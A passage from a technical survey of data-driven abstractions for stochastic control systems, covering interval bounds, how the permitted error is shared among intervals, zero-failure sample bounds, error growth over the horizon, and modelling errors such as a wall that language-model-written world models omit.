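2. It draws a ball around each recorded state, with a radius of $L$ times the distance from the starting point to the farthest point of the cell. With the same noise, the system would have landed in this ball from anywhere in the cell.
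3. It counts the balls that lie entirely inside $s'$ and the balls that touch $s'$.
4. It computes the lower limit from the first count and the upper limit from the second, using the Clopper–Pearson method.

If $m$ balls touch $s'$ and the interval may be wrong with probability at most $\beta'$, the upper limit $\hat P$ is the solution of

$$\sum_{\ell=0}^{m}\binom{M}{\ell}\hat P^{\,\ell}(1-\hat P)^{M-\ell}=\frac{\beta'}{2}.$$

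If the true probability were above $\hat P$, a count as low as $m$ would have a probability below $\beta'/2$.

Suppose that out of 10,000 balls, 2,000 lie inside the successor and 3,000 touch it. With $\beta' = 10^{-6}$, the interval is about $[0.18,0.32]$. Even unlimited data with the same proportions would only narrow it to $[0.2,0.3]$. Narrowing it further requires smaller cells or a smaller valid value of $L$.

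### Sharing out the permitted error

The bound for a whole task relies on every interval being right. The probability that at least one of $n$ intervals is wrong is at most the sum of their separate error probabilities, whether or not the errors are independent. DARSY therefore divides the total permitted error $\beta$ equally among the intervals, so that $\beta'=\beta/n$. The intervals widen slowly as $\beta'$ shrinks. For a transition that never occurs in 10,000 samples, reducing $\beta'$ from one in a million to one in a billion raises the upper limit only from 0.0015 to 0.0021. If the engineer also estimates $L$ from data, the probability that this estimate is too low adds to $\beta$.

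The count $n$ must include every interval that could have influenced the result. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (Nazeri, Badings and colleagues, 2025) uses 200 million samples in a car-parking example and allows each interval an error probability of 0.05/10,000. The model has 8,199 transitions, fewer than 10,000, so the paper concludes with at least 95% confidence that the whole model is correct. This count appears too low. Each final interval combines the intervals of nine smaller cells, and the program uses the same data to choose among 121 inputs for each cell. Counting all the candidates gives more than 20 million intervals. The correction would widen the statistical margins by roughly 30 to 60%.

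Nazeri, Soudjani and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems*, reduce the number of intervals by estimating each coordinate of the next state separately, as Mathiesen and colleagues do for known systems. On a unicycle model with 125,000 cells, this raised the guaranteed probability of success from 0.0009 to 0.268 with 1,000 samples per cell and action, and from 0.861 to 0.922 with 25,000. Because all the intervals hold simultaneously, the guarantee covers every policy for the finite model, including one optimised on the same data.

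### Confidence over the data, probability over the runs

DARSY returns a policy $\pi$ and a number $\lambda$ that satisfy

$$\mathbb P_{\text{data}}\Big[\Pr\nolimits_\pi(\text{the task succeeds})\ge\lambda\Big]\ \ge\ 1-\beta.$$

The inner probability is over runs of the real system under the finished policy, and the outer one is over the data collected. Suppose $\lambda=0.937$ and $\beta=0.001$. If 1,000 engineers each collected their own data and ran the tool, we would expect at most one of them to get a false bound. For the others, the policy would fail in at most 6.3% of runs on average.

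The two risks have different consequences. If 1,000 robots use the same policy, their guarantee depends on one dataset. If that dataset is misleading, the bound is wrong for the entire fleet on every run, and more runs do not average out the error. High confidence also does not make a policy safe. With $\lambda=0.5$ and $\beta$ at one in a billion, the engineer can be almost certain that the bound holds, but it still allows failure in half of all runs.

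### Ten thousand samples without a failure

Suppose a policy takes $N=10{,}000$ independent test steps without a failure, and the permitted error $\delta$ is one in a million. Hoeffding's two-sided inequality bounds the probability of failure per step by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}\approx0.027.$$

The exact one-sided binomial bound is the value of $p$ at which $N$ steps without failure have probability $\delta$:

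$$(1-p)^N=\delta,\qquad p=1-\delta^{1/N}\approx0.0014.$$

If the same per-step bound $p$ holds in every state the policy visits, the policy's probability of failing within 100 steps is at most $1-(1-p)^{100}$. This is 0.93 with Hoeffding's bound and 0.13 with the exact bound.

Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin for every observed frequency, although frequencies near 0 vary much less from sample to sample than frequencies near one half. Its margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, while the exact bound for a test without failures shrinks almost as fast as $1/N$. Reaching a margin of 0.0014 with Hoeffding's inequality would take almost four million samples.

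Even 0.13 is a weak result for a policy that never failed in the test. Reducing it to 0.001 would take about 1.4 million steps without failure, and an abstraction needs that many steps for each cell and action.

### What DARSY could guarantee

No finite sample can rule out a transition, so even a successor that no ball touches has a positive upper limit. With a limit of 0.0014 each, a thousand such cells could together receive all the probability not already assigned by the lower limits of other cells. DARSY avoids this with two independent batches of samples. The first, smaller batch selects a region of likely successors. The second provides intervals for the cells in that region and a single upper limit on the probability of leaving it, which counts as failure in the model.

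Badings and colleagues tested DARSY on ten simulated systems with $\beta=0.001$. Each pair in the table gives the guaranteed probability of success, first for an ordinary interval model and then for a model that also has intervals on groups of cells.

| Task | Abstract states | 1,000 samples per cell and action | 10,000 samples | 100,000 samples | Simulated success (10,000 samples) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
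| Wheeled robot that must dry off if it gets wet | 901 | 0.474 / 0.495 | 0.937 / 0.939 | 0.993 / 0.993 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Car building momentum to climb a hill | 250,501 | 0.055 / 0.059 | 0.770 / 0.772 | 0.974 / 0.974 | 1.000 / 1.000 |
| Pendulum with Gaussian noise | 40,201 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0.146 | 0.622 / 0.743 | 0.967 / 1.000 |
| Keeping a room's temperature within limits | 102 | 0.021 / 0.246 | 0.302 / 0.696 | 0.548 / 0.800 | 0.993 / 0.993 |

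The zero-failure calculation explains most of the hill car's results. Its interval model has about 32 million intervals, so each may be wrong with probability only about $3\times10^{-11}$. If no sample leaves the region of likely successors, the upper limit on the probability of leaving it is 0.025 per step with 1,000 samples, 0.0025 with 10,000 and 0.00025 with 100,000. Over 105 steps, these limits alone would reduce a success probability of 1 to 0.07, 0.77 and 0.974, close to the bounds in the table.

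The largest sample for this car contains about 75 billion transitions. A laptop generated them and built the model in 17 minutes, but nobody could collect that many from a real car. DARSY also needs a simulator that can restart from any chosen state.

More data does not always improve the guarantee. On a second temperature task, the ordinary interval model still gave a guarantee of 0 with 100,000 samples, while placing intervals on groups of cells raised it to 0.738.

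For tasks that never end, if every transition has a positive upper limit, the adversary can move a little probability to an unsafe cell at every step, so the system eventually fails in the model with probability 1. Nazeri and colleagues prove that the guaranteed probability of staying safe forever is then 0 for every controller and any amount of data, even if the real probability is close to 1. An engineer who knows how large the noise can be can solve this problem by excluding impossible transitions.

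### When the model is slightly wrong

Now suppose that the finite model gives one distribution per state and that this distribution is slightly wrong. Fix the policy, and let $P$ be the real transition probabilities and $\hat P$ the model's. Assume that in every state the two next-state distributions are within $\varepsilon$ in total variation, so that no event's probability differs by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $p_k(s)$ and $\hat p_k(s)$ be the real and modelled probabilities of failure within $k$ steps. Then

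$$|p_k(s)-\hat p_k(s)|\le k\varepsilon.$$

The proof is by induction. With no steps left, both probabilities are 1 in a failure state and 0 elsewhere. If the bound holds for $k$ steps, then for one more step

$$|p_{k+1}(s)-\hat p_{k+1}(s)|\le\sum_{s'}P(s,s')\,|p_k(s')-\hat p_k(s')|+\Big|\sum_{s'}\big(P(s,s')-\hat P(s,s')\big)\,\hat p_k(s')\Big|\le k\varepsilon+\varepsilon.$$

The first sum is an average of errors that are each at most $k\varepsilon$. The second is at most $\varepsilon$ because the values $\hat p_k(s')$ lie between 0 and 1.

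With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $k=100$ steps, the real probability of failure can differ from the computed one by at most 0.1, so a computed probability of 0.02 guarantees only that the real one is at most 0.12. The error bound reaches 1 and becomes useless at 1,000 steps, which a robot making ten decisions a second takes in less than two minutes.

The bound can't be much better without further assumptions. If the model predicts no failures and the real system fails with probability 0.001 at every step, the probability that it has failed is 0.095 after 100 steps and 0.63 after 1,000, and it tends to 1. The discounted bounds for latent models avoid this growth only by giving late failures less weight.

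Tasks that tend to end soon allow a better bound. If every step of the real system has probability at least $\alpha$ of ending the run, in success or failure, then the largest error $x$ satisfies $x\le(1-\alpha)x+\varepsilon$, so it is at most $\varepsilon/\alpha$ for any horizon. A careful attempt by the machine from the earlier examples ends the run with probability 0.4, so an error of 0.001 per step changes its overall probability of failure by at most 0.0025. The change is exactly 0.0025 if the machine fails with probability 0.101 per attempt instead of 0.1 and finishes with probability 0.299 instead of 0.3.

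### Errors that no interval covers

Some errors make the computed bound wrong however narrow and statistically correct the intervals are.

Suppose nobody records the machine's temperature, and all 10,000 samples are first attempts by a cool machine. With $\beta'$ at one in a million, the intervals give an upper bound of about 0.29 on the probability of eventual failure under careful attempts, and more data would bring it closer to 0.25. But if the first attempt heats the machine, each later attempt fails with probability 0.2 and finishes with probability 0.2. The true probability of eventual failure is then $0.1+0.6\times0.5=0.4$. The intervals are correct for a cool machine, but the model also applies them to a hot one. To fix this, the engineer has to add temperature to the state or collect data that cover the hot machine.

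A wrong label leaves the transition probabilities correct but makes the bound apply to the wrong event. If the map of a building omits a stairwell, a proof that a robot avoids every area marked "unsafe" with probability 0.99 may be correct, but the robot could still fall down the stairs. The proof by Badings and Abate requires matched real and abstract states to have the same labels, and DARSY takes the labels as given. If the engineer knows which areas are doubtful, the engineer can either mark them all as unsafe or compute an upper bound on the probability of entering them and add it to the bound on the probability of failure.

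Perception can fail in a similar way. DARSY's controller looks up its action by cell, so a camera error can make it use the action for another cell. If the probability of such an error is at most $\varepsilon$ at each step, errors add at most $k\varepsilon$ to the probability of failure within $k$ steps. The bound $\varepsilon$ has to hold during the runs themselves. A low average error on test images doesn't ensure this, because a camera that fails only when the sun is low may fail every evening on a robot that drives west.

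When noise is dependent across steps, the data provide less evidence and the model can give wrong probabilities. If the 10,000 steps without failure came from 100 runs of 100 steps, and the wind stayed the same throughout each run, there may be only 100 independent observations. The exact bound then rises from 0.0014 to 0.13. The model also assumes that the noise at each step is independent. Suppose wind pushes a vehicle left or right by 10 centimetres per step with equal probability, and the vehicle leaves its lane after five pushes to the left. Data about single steps look the same whether the pushes are independent or the wind keeps one direction throughout a run, but the probability of leaving the lane within five steps is 1/32 in the first case and 1/2 in the second.

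The factored models of Nazeri and colleagues also require the noise in different coordinates to be independent. If two coordinates always move together, left or right with probability 1/2 each, then both move left with probability 1/2, but the factored model gives 1/4. Nazeri and colleagues prove that widening the separate intervals, however far, cannot make the model contain the true joint distribution, because the model allows only products of one distribution per coordinate.

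### A mode that the data never show

*An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) studies models that a language model writes as code. A program passes the acceptance test if it reproduces every transition in a sample of random runs, and a planner then uses it to choose actions. In one test system, a cart can earn a small reward on the left, while a wall blocks its way to a larger reward on the right. The paper compares a planner that has the true model with one whose model omits the wall but is otherwise exact.

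If a fraction $r$ of random runs hits the wall, then $N$ independent runs all miss it with probability $(1-r)^N$, a formula that a companion paper on discrete games, *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026), also uses. In one setting $r$ was 0.0114, so an acceptance test with 40 runs would miss the wall with probability 0.63. Yet the planner with the incomplete model drove into the wall in all 20 episodes, because its model showed a clear path to the larger reward, and it stayed there because it kept making the same plan. Its average return was 0.02, compared with 17.77 for the planner with the true model.

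The study does not test interval abstractions, which depend less on where random runs go because they sample every cell and action. But a wall violates the assumption behind DARSY's balls, because two carts that start close together can have very different speeds one step later. In the experiments, all samples for a cell started at its centre. If a wall affects only the carts near one edge of the cell, these samples will miss the effect however many are taken, and the 99.9% confidence does not account for the resulting error.

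When the Lipschitz assumption does hold, a large error can't be confined to a very small region. Aguilar Martín proves that if two models have Lipschitz constants of at most $L$ and their predictions differ by $\eta$ at some point, they differ by more than $\varepsilon$ everywhere within a distance of $(\eta-\varepsilon)/(2L)$ of that point. For $L=1$, $\eta=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this distance is 0.45.

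If a random fault has probability 0.00001 at each step during sampling, 10,000 samples will contain no instance of it about 90% of the time, but the upper limit of 0.0014 still allows for it. The limit doesn't allow for a fault that was impossible during sampling, such as skidding on ice when all the data come from summer.

### Widening, monitoring and re-estimating

An engineer who suspects an error of up to $\varepsilon$ can add every distribution within that distance to each ambiguity set, and robust value iteration then accounts for the error. For the machine's careful attempts, this gives the bound of 0.2525 found above. Badings and Abate use wider sets for a car whose steering and drag coefficients are known only to within a range because data are limited. A wider range covers larger estimation errors but makes the guarantee looser. The engineer can also reserve a probability $\varepsilon$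 at every step for an unforeseen failure. With $\varepsilon=0.001$, this can add almost 0.1 to the failure bound over 100 steps.

Runtime monitoring compares what happens with what the model predicts. Aguilar Martín's results show why this is useful. A statistical guarantee based on the acceptance test covered only 1.9% of the states and actions for which the misled planner queried its model. Since that model was exact away from the wall, a monitor could have detected the error at the first contact, and the cart would not have had to stay there for the rest of the 80-step episode. The paper also analyses planners that fence off such boundaries during use. The cart's wall is a single point, but the effort of fencing grows exponentially with the dimension of the boundary.

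In a noisy system, a single unlikely event is weak evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose the model allows some event with probability at most 0.0014 per step, and a monitor raises an alarm if it counts seven or more in 1,000 steps. If the model is right and the steps are independent, the probability of a false alarm is below 0.001. If the real probability is 0.01 per step, the monitor raises the alarm with probability 0.87. If the event is a crash, this alarm comes too late, so the monitor has to track something harmless that becomes more frequent before crashes do, such as unusually large prediction errors. The monitor also can't detect a stairwell that is missing from the map if it uses the same map as the controller.

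After an alarm, the engineer can collect new data and estimate the model again. Each new model can be wrong too, so the permitted error probabilities add up. Allowing $\beta/2$ for the first model, $\beta/4$ for the second and so on keeps the total below $\beta$.

New data help only if the learning method can find the missing rule. In Aguilar Martín's experiments with one-dimensional limits, such as the cart's wall, GPT-5 models wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts when the sample contained the event. When the rule involved a two-dimensional region, none of 156 attempts recovered it. In one test, the samples covered more of the region's boundary. A three-line least-squares fit, which assumed that the region was a disc and only had to find its centre and radius, recovered the region from every sample, while the language model recovered it from none.
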